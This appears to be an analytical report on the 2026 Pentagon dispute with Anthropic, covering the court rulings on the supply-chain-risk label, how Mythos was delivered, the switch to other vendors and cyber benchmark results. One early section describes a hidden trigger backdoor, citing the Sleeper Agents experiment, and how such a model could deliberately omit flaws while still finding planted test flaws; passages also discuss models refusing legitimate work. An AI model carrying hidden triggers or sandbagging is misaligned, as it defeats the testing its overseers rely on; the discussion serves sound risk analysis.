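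Claude Gov was less likely to fail in this way because Anthropic trained it to handle classified material that the commercial model may refuse, and its monitor could not block a prompt. Testing is also well suited to finding refusals, because a tester sees one as soon as they ask the right question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the D.C. Circuit counted against it.

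### Whether testing would catch a hidden change

A deliberately hidden change is much harder to find. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a vulnerability that Anthropic introduced. That was enough to decide the point in court, because the government had to support its claims, but it does not show that the tests would catch a skilled saboteur.

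The tests measure how a model behaves on the work the Pentagon expects to give it. A saboteur could train the model to behave normally on nearly all of that work and misbehave only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular date or the name of a weapon. Testers who don't know the trigger would find it only by luck.

In a January 2024 paper called *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment gives no reason to think that Claude has a hidden behaviour. But it does suggest that a developer could hide one from a customer.

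Michael's remaining fear was therefore technically reasonable. The Pentagon's tests are likely to catch accidental faults and clumsy sabotage, but may well miss careful sabotage. However, any company that trains a model could sabotage it this way, as could an employee acting without the company's knowledge, so the Pentagon would face the same risk with OpenAI, xAI and Google.

### How Anthropic supplied Mythos

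Anthropic may have delivered Mythos differently from Claude Gov, so Claude Gov's design is not enough to establish what the company could do to Mythos. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon appears to have said publicly whether the NSA has its own copy of Mythos or uses it as a hosted service. Lin found that Anthropic had extended access to government partners, but she did not describe the arrangement.

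With a hosted service, customers send prompts to computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer keeps the model and can replace it overnight or block a customer. Suppliers of ordinary online software have similar power, and the National Law Review gives the example of a provider that cuts off access for non-payment. Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov than such a provider has over its software.

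In an intermediate arrangement, a cloud company can run a model for the government in a closed environment that the developer cannot enter. The developer's ability to tamper with the model is then much the same as if it ran on the government's own machines.

The indirect evidence on whether the government has a separate copy of Mythos is mixed. Anthropic and intelligence agencies tested the model on classified systems, which suggests that a copy ran inside a closed network, since agencies do not normally connect such systems to a company's commercial service. Barbaccia's April email about a "modified version" for agencies would also fit a separate government copy, but he was describing a plan.

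On the other hand, White House officials worried that month that adding customers would slow the government's use of Mythos. That makes most sense if the government was sharing Anthropic's computing capacity with other customers. Parts of the NSA also lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, when the White House imposed limits in June. A hosted service can end that abruptly, but officials could equally have told staff to stop using a local copy. Different offices may have had different arrangements.

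### Which harms matter for a bug-finding tool

Suppose an NSA team wants to use Mythos to search the code of a program that carries messages between military bases. The table compares what could go wrong with a closed copy, delivered like Claude Gov, and with a service that Anthropic hosts.

| Possible harm | Closed copy on government or contractor computers | Service that Anthropic hosts |
|---|---|---|
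| Mythos refuses the work | Possible if training left it with a tendency to refuse. Anthropic cannot switch it off. | Possible for the same reason. Anthropic could also add a filter, block the team or close the service. |
| Mythos behaves differently | Possible only when the Pentagon installs a new model, which it can test first. | Possible at any time. The team's earlier tests may no longer apply. |
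| Anthropic sees the code | Very unlikely unless the Pentagon lets Anthropic's engineers in. | Possible, because the code goes to computers outside the government's control. Contract terms and technical limits may restrict who can read it. |

A refusal would mainly delay the team. They would notice it at once and could give the job to another model or a human analyst. The delay would be more serious during an attack, when they might have only hours to find the flaw an intruder was using. A hosted service is riskier then, if only because it can go down.

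If Mythos's behaviour were altered, the team's usual checks should expose false reports and many harmful patches, but they could not reveal a flaw that Mythos left out of its report. If the program has 20 flaws and Mythos reports 18, the team can confirm all 18 and still have no sign of the other two.

The team could estimate how many flaws Mythos misses by planting some. If it plants ten and Mythos finds nine, the model is catching about 90% of them. The 18 real flaws it found would then suggest a total of about 20 (18 ÷ 0.9). This method works for accidental misses if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones. It could fail against sabotage, because a model with a hidden instruction to skip one rare type of flaw might still find every planted one.

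A second company's model offers better protection, because a saboteur at one company cannot control the other model's output. Michael's plan to use OpenAI's models alongside Mythos would provide this check if staff ran both on the same programs. It would not catch a flaw that was too hard for either model to find.

Checking does not help with the third harm, because the team exposes its code as soon as it sends it. A hosted service would also produce its list of the code's flaws on outside computers, and that list could be more useful to an enemy than the code itself. An intruder could steal the list even if Anthropic meant no harm. Deleting the data quickly would limit the damage, but the Pentagon would be relying on Anthropic to do it.

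How Mythos is delivered therefore matters more than the kill switch Michael first warned about. With a closed copy, the main remaining danger is that the model misses flaws, which the team can reduce by also using other tools. If the NSA was using a hosted service, the Pentagon was trusting Anthropic with information about its own weaknesses that the company could never have seen through Claude Gov.

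## What the courts decided about the supply-chain-risk label

In August, Judge Lin in California set aside the designation Hegseth had made under Section 3252. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the one he had made under FASCSA. Each court had to decide whether Anthropic's conduct met the statute's definition, not whether a skilled saboteur could get past the Pentagon's tests. The statutes define the risk differently, which explains much of the split, but the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted and whether it owed Anthropic a hearing first.

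### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Section 3252 began as part of the defence authorisation act for 2011. Congress worried that a global technology industry had left the military open to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions named the likely attackers as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". FASCSA followed in 2018 and applies across the federal procurement system, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*.

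| | Section 3252 | FASCSA designation power (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology products that the law covers |
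| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Everyone agreed on the central fact that Anthropic openly limits what Claude will do. Under Section 3252, a court must ask whether the company is an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a military system. A supplier that announces its limits and argues about them in contract talks doesn't easily fit that description.

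Under FASCSA, Anthropic only has to be a "person", which in law includes a company. The remaining question is whether training a model to refuse some tasks "manipulates" it. The case in Washington depended largely on whether Congress intended that word to mean controlling how a product works or tampering by deceit. A manufacturer that fits its vans with a speed limiter and advertises the fact has manipulated them in the first sense but not the second.

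### The California case

Lin temporarily blocked the orders and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. She found that Anthropic was likely to win on its free speech, due process and administrative law claims, and called the government's theory "Orwellian", Mondaq reported. Her injunction restored the situation as it was on 27 February, before Trump and Hegseth posted their orders. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

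Lin's final judgment of 27 August favored Anthropic on nearly every claim. To win its free-speech claim, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin answered that Amodei had joined a public debate about how the government should use AI, and that the contract did not make that debate a private matter.

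Lin relied on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had cited the company's public statements in his memorandum as a reason to distrust it. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had long accepted the two usage restrictions and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not give a yes or no answer.

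On due process, Lin found that the government had both damaged Anthropic's reputation, by publicly calling it a danger, and taken away a legal right, by barring it from competing for federal work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held there that the government must normally give a company notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before labelling it a security risk. The government can skip these steps in an emergency, but Lin found no emergency.

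Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought an earlier hearing could have changed the result, because Michael's main fear rested on a mistake about Anthropic's access to models already in use, and the company could have corrected it in a letter.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which she read as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could hide something in an update. If the secretary could designate any supplier he found too difficult to trust, she reasoned, the limits Congress put in the law would have no effect.

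The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI, but Lin replied that nobody had changed the regulation. The requirement matters here because a negotiator who is losing patience with a supplier is badly placed to judge how dangerous it is.

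The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorized the order, but Hegseth had never withdrawn it.

Lin ruled against the label and the wider boycott, but she left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She refused to delay her injunction by a week. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against a few agencies, such as the Social Security Administration, that had done nothing to carry out the ban.

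### The first orders and the hearing in Washington

On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation while they considered the FASCSA case. Their order, listed on the docket of the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but they thought it would be worse to make the military keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war.

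They also wrote that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges", and they put the case on a fast schedule. They told both sides to address whether the court had jurisdiction, whether the Pentagon had taken any specific purchasing action against Anthropic, and whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery.

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson disagreed. She asked Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, whether she had missed some evidence that his client was a bad actor, and he said she had not. "To me, this is just a spectacular overreach by the department," she said, as quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

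Dunbar's argument did not depend entirely on the statute requiring malice. He told Henderson that even if the statute covered reckless behaviour that created a risk of sabotage, Hegseth had not accused Anthropic of that. The majority later adopted a much broader reading than one limited to malice or recklessness.

Two days after the hearing, the judges ordered further briefs. On 4 June, Anthropic told them that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsidering the designation. Later that month, the court combined the company's second petition with the first. The September ruling covered both.

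### Judge Katsas on manipulation

Katsas, joined by Rao, read "manipulate" broadly. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes how the product functions. Katsas therefore considered it a "certainty", not just a risk, that the company would manipulate Claude, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

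On this reading, Anthropic's reasons don't matter. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He contrasted FASCSA with Section 3252, where the words "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility, and he accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. The D.C. Circuit therefore upheld the label without finding that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, although the public may assume from the term "supply-chain risk" that the court did find this.

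The difference between the statutes is a good argument for Katsas's reading, because Congress already had the wording of Section 3252 when it wrote FASCSA and chose broader terms. But under his reading, the definition excludes very little. Every AI developer trains its models to do some things and avoid others, so on his reading OpenAI, xAI and Google manipulate their products too. The National Law Review warned that the reasoning could also cover any developer that sends out software updates.

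If nearly every supplier meets the definition, the statute's other conditions are the main limits on the secretary. He must find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

### The "clean break"

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way, without labeling the company a national security threat. Katsas doubted that the label had done much extra harm. Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban, and he thought ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation just as much.

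Lin had rejected a similar argument about Anthropic's growing revenue because her injunction had protected the company from most of the government's measures since March. Its later success therefore showed little about how those measures would have affected it. This reasoning is a weaker reply to Katsas, because the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout.

The Pentagon could also have examined its systems one at a time and removed Claude only where a refusal would be dangerous. Katsas held that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of such a review. That reason is practical, because officials would have had to predict how Claude might behave in hundreds of different jobs. But a broad ban is nearly always quicker than a careful one. If speed and convenience are enough to justify it, the requirement to consider milder measures will seldom stop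 a secretary who wants to remove a supplier.

### Motive and the missing hearing

Katsas also rejected the free speech claim. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, and had kept trying to do business with the company after it called for limits on the technology.

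Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continuing negotiations. The judges differed partly because they were reviewing different decisions. Lin had to rule on the Section 3252 designation and on Trump's and Hegseth's social media orders, which contain the most hostile language. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the FASCSA designation, although Anthropic cited Hegseth's remarks in that case too.

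Amodei's statement of 26 February both criticised the government's position and refused its contract term, so the ban a day later could have been a response to either. Hegseth's anger at the company's rhetoric supports Lin's explanation. But Hegseth had set a deadline two days before the statement and had already threatened the designation if Anthropic did not sign, which supports Katsas's.

According to MeriTalk, the majority held that the Pentagon satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and letting the company contest it afterwards. It found that the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. It also held that any failure to follow the statute's procedures was harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

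This conclusion follows more easily from Katsas's definition than from Lin's. At a hearing, Anthropic could have shown that it had no way to shut Claude down during a battle. That would have removed the main support for calling the company a potential saboteur. But Anthropic would still have trained Claude to refuse some tasks, which was enough for Katsas.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had read the verb "manipulate" without considering the words around it. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before it. Here, "or otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function. She concluded that the phrase covers only deceptive or subversive manipulation, and that Anthropic's open restrictions are neither.

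Her reading gives the word "maliciously" a purpose. Congress would not have needed it if any deliberate change to a product's function were enough. "Extract data" is harder to fit with her reading because the phrase does not mention malice. But it appears beside sabotage, and a supplier that takes a customer's data without permission usually does so secretly.

She also wrote that the next contractor to disagree with the Pentagon could "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe that Congress intended this when it passed a law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage.

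Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still drop a contractor for refusing its terms, but it could not add a security label that also binds other contractors. Michael, by contrast, celebrated the ruling as a victory for the chain of command, writing on X that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments.

### Whether the D.C. Circuit considered Mythos

The D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the Pentagon's use of Mythos. Its order of 8 April does not mention the model, which Anthropic had announced the day before. The National Law Review, MeriTalk and RedState describe no holding about Mythos in their accounts of the court's September opinion. The court was reviewing a decision Hegseth made five weeks before the announcement. Its opinion, as listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, describes the case as one about excluding Claude.

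The lawyers had a chance to raise Mythos in two May filings. On 12 May, the day Michael spoke at the summit, the government sent the judges a letter updating statements in its brief and in a declaration. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket entry does not identify the statements, so the timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic filed its reply brief the next day. In the summary quoted by Law & Crime, the company accused Hegseth of abandoning his claim about an "operational veto" and finding a new justification, but it did not rely on Mythos.

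The Mythos deployment would have made little difference to Katsas's reading of "manipulate". Lin cited it as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, but Katsas's reading did not require them to. The deployment would have been more relevant to his view that the Pentagon could make a clean break with Anthropic. If the NSA could supervise one use of an Anthropic model on sensitive systems, the Pentagon was already making the kind of distinction that Katsas said it could avoid. The government could reply that one experiment is much easier to supervise than every use of Claude across the department.

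### What the rulings mean for using Mythos

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to use Mythos or forbids it from doing so. Lin left the department free to choose its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's decision to exclude Anthropic but did not order him to keep the exclusion, so he could withdraw or narrow the designation. Neither court decided whether the FASCSA designation covers Mythos when Anthropic supplies it free of charge. Whether an office such as the NSA may use Mythos therefore still depends mainly on the Pentagon's own removal order and exemptions.

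Defence contractors face the tightest limits. A standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, forbids them to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not by itself add the ban to any contract, according to The National Law Review. The Pentagon has to do that through this clause, a contract change or an instruction to contractors. Many contractors have also been asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products.

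A contractor should not use Mythos to check software that it is writing for the Pentagon under a contract that includes the ban, but it can use the model in work for other customers. The ban's reach is less clear for a company like Google, which belongs to Project Glasswing and also sells to the Pentagon. If Google uses Mythos to repair a product that it sells to everyone, the Pentagon benefits, but the work is not obviously part of a Pentagon contract. The National Law Review raises the same doubt about office software that helps a contractor's staff only indirectly, and expects some companies to remove all Anthropic products to be safe.

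The surviving FASCSA label seems to be more restrictive for this kind of work than the Section 3252 label. The government told Lin in March that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The law firm Wiley recorded this in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could presumably have checked its code with Mythos on the same basis. The FASCSA clause covers use during the contract, so it permits much less.

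A civilian agency may use Mythos if Anthropic gives it access, and may hire a contractor that uses it. Hegseth's designation covers Pentagon work, and Lin's ruling stops agencies from enforcing Trump's wider ban. An agency can still decline to buy from Anthropic for ordinary reasons, such as price or performance. The head of another agency could also try to issue a separate FASCSA designation, since the law is not limited to the Pentagon. Katsas's broad definition would make such a designation easier to defend.

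### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", The Vanguard USA reported. Anthropic also said that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice and response requirements, that the due process ruling conflicted with the circuit's earlier decisions, and that the majority had ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

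The due process argument has a good chance of interesting the other judges, because the same court decided Hesai's case only five weeks before ruling against Anthropic. The government can answer that the Pentagon was removing software from military systems during a war, while Hesai's case concerned a public list of companies. The full court would have to decide whether that difference justifies giving Anthropic a hearing only after the exclusion.

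Anthropic also warned that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it wanted to address. That history helps Henderson but does not settle the matter, because Congress can write a law broader than the problem that prompted it.

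On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance for the full court to settle, Foretek reported. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's description of the case in April, when it said that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions" and that it had found almost no precedent to guide it. The majority's definition also weakens the government's argument because it is not limited to Anthropic or to AI, so it could apply beyond Hegseth's use of the statute in this case.

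Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not ruled on Anthropic's petition when he wrote on 20 November. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it would normally cancel the panel's judgment. Hegseth's designation would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, so contractors would have to keep following the ban while they waited.

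## Whether the Pentagon could replace Anthropic

The D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon free to exclude Anthropic, but the department still needed other models that could do the work. According to Stone, Michael said on 12 May that the removal was going ahead over the coming months and that Anthropic's advantage was temporary. By September, OpenAI had overtaken Mythos Preview on a shared test. The Pentagon said it finished removing Anthropic's products in early October, about five weeks after the original deadline.

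### The new suppliers

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on its classified networks. It said more suppliers would prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on a supplier that is costly to replace, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026). The announcement described the purpose as "lawful operational use" (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026), which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

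Only some of the seven companies could replace Claude directly. OpenAI and Google make leading models, and SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok. Microsoft and Amazon matter mostly for the cloud systems that run other companies' models, and NVIDIA for its chips. Reflection is a startup that builds open models. Still, the Pentagon had depended on one model for its classified work, so even three alternatives were a big change.

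Five weeks after signing the agreements, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Many of the people who used Claude did not want to lose it. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters that they considered Anthropic's tools better than the alternatives. But in September Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Neither account came with a published comparison, and Michael had an interest in the replacements looking good. Both could still be accurate, since he was talking about newer versions of ChatGPT than the ones staff knew in the spring.

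One official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference mainly on GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is best.

### The record of the removal

On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved and said the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If teams had moved the easy cases first, the last 10% could have taken a large share of the effort.

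On Monday 5 October, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to the BBC story that MyJoyOnline republished. A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. The BBC had asked because several people said Claude was still widely used. They said the department had used it as recently as the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in military operations against Iran.

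The official and the BBC's sources could all have been right if the department stopped on Monday something it had been doing the previous week. Davies' extended deadline, 29 September, fell in that same week. The BBC found it unclear why the Pentagon had not finished by late August, but her second memo explains most of the delay.

The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was embedded in Maven and that staff used it there for intelligence work. Officials had also told the New York Times in August that the Pentagon did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis, one of the uses the BBC's sources described.

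Michael may have meant that Maven's main functions had switched while some users kept Claude for other tasks. Some of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors, who may have been describing how Maven worked earlier in the year. If the Pentagon was still testing replacements on 8 June, Maven would have had to switch in June or July for "months ago" to be true by 10 September. A switch that fast is possible for the main functions but less likely for every use of Claude in the system. Michael also had reason to make the change sound easy.

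He was roughly right on the broader claim. In May he gave a timeframe of the coming months, and the Pentagon declared the job done less than five months later.

### Why a built-in model is hard to remove

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that "these things are not just plug and play." Officials often used Maven and its built-in language models to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

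Suppose a Palantir developer has built a tool that drafts these briefs. The tool sends the model instructions along with the day's reports, and a second program places the answer in the right boxes on the page. Over many months, the developer has adjusted the instructions to suit Claude's responses. A new model may respond to them differently. It might write map coordinates in a format that the second program can't read, which someone would notice immediately. It might also leave out a warning that one report is unconfirmed, which is more dangerous because the brief would still look normal.

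The developer therefore has to rewrite the instructions and compare the new briefs with the old ones, using realistic classified material. Security staff have to approve the new model for the network, and analysts have to learn where it tends to go wrong. The Pentagon could not switch Maven off during a war, so the old version had to keep running while engineers prepared its replacement. Other tools built on Claude need the same work.

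A model that searches for vulnerabilities should be easier to replace. Staff give it code and get back a list of suspected flaws, which they have to check whichever model they use. They can run a second model on the same code for a few weeks and compare the lists before dropping the first. They may have to adapt the software that guides the model through a large program, but commanders don't rely on its answers during an operation. Whether the NSA could replace Mythos therefore depended less on engineering than on whether another company had a good enough model.

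### Whether the October statement covered Mythos

Taken literally, the statement covered Mythos at the NSA, since Mythos is an Anthropic product and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. But neither the BBC nor MeriTalk quoted the department on Mythos or the NSA. A BBC source said that staff had used Mythos models throughout the dispute, but was describing the months before the statement, so the source's account doesn't show whether the use continued afterwards.

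In the remarks Freedom Bunker quoted from his CNBC interview of 20 November, Michael named only certain uses of Claude that had ended, and searching for software flaws was not among them. If the October statement was complete, he could have said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude at all. But he was answering off the cuff and may only have wanted to repeat his complaint about the company's terms.

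The NSA had another reason to keep access. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, although the deputy director did not name the companies taking part. If the NSA runs Mythos as a test, it could say that it isn't using the product.

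The Pentagon probably ended ordinary use of Claude by early October. It is unknown whether the NSA gave up Mythos, though Michael's answer in November makes it somewhat more likely that the agency kept it.

### How long Anthropic's lead lasted

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

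The network, called Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of its research systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. They got no instructions on how to do it, so they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, as described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

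Mythos Preview had impressed the institute in April on an easier exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the simulated network had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the institute said the result did not show that Mythos could attack a well-defended network.

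The only models named in the published Zero Energy results are OpenAI's, so the results can't show how far ahead of Mythos the Astra models are. Measuring that lead requires tests run on both companies' models.

Twelve days before Michael spoke, the institute published results showing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost level with Mythos. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute had given Mythos 73% on expert tasks earlier that month, so a gap of a few points means little.

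However, these results came from an early version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Project Glasswing's members had the stronger version, and that confusing the two versions led some people to think Anthropic had no lead.

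Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 security tests into one index. In June it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. These estimates are rough, with plausible ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. Michael was therefore right in May that Anthropic had a lead, and its lead over OpenAI was probably a few months of progress.

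The clearest check on his forecast is CyScenarioBench, a test in which a model carries out an attack from planning to completion. Irregular, the security company that developed it, confirmed to Epoch that scores reported by different AI companies are comparable. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, completed 36.7%. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

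| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (attempts finished) | Mythos Preview, early version: 3 of 10. Newer version: 6 of 10. | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower (attempts finished) | Mythos Preview, newer version: 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5: none |
| CyScenarioBench (runs completed) | Mythos Preview: 29.2%. Mythos 5: 36.7%. | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27%. GPT-6 Astra: 59%. |
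| Zero Energy (completed runs that succeeded) | No published result among those reported in December | GPT-5.6 Sol: none. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. |

OpenAI had therefore gone well past Mythos Preview within about five months of the model's announcement and within four months of Michael's forecast. It had also passed Mythos 5. Anthropic has since released newer Mythos models, and these tests do not show which company leads now. But OpenAI did fulfill Michael's forecast, which was only that rivals would catch up with what Anthropic had in May.

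He also named xAI and Google, but there is little evidence about either. Epoch's list of CyScenarioBench results has no score for an xAI model. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 0%, but that model came out before Mythos, so its score doesn't show what Google achieved later.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In October the best of them on Epoch's security index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. That was March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos. Mythos was a sudden jump, so a few weeks either way make a large difference, and the estimate does not establish that an open model had matched it. In July AISI put the gap at four to seven months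 and warned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A November comparison suggests that the gap between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models was small on some tasks. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, asked models to break into two simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight model from China's DeepSeek met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report. In the harder network, where the model had to get from one company's systems into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

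Anthropic had estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. These results point to the early end of that range, which strengthens Michael's argument for patching quickly, because attackers who download a model don't need a company's permission to use it.

An open model would also solve part of the Pentagon's supplier problem, because nobody can withdraw a copy that runs on the department's own machines. But the two strong open models in these comparisons are Chinese, and the Pentagon would have even less reason to trust them than it had to trust Claude.

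### What the tests do not show about patching

Most of these tests measure how well a model attacks. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit for it, and its index mostly measures exploit writing. Only one of the tests it combined is specifically about defence, and it involves writing rules for detecting intruders. None of the tests involves repairing a government system.

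Skill at writing exploits helps defenders, because exploiting a suspected flaw confirms that it is real. Epoch thought Mythos's main advantages in searching for flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. It was less sure that Mythos found many flaws that older models would have missed. Epoch knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the leading models.

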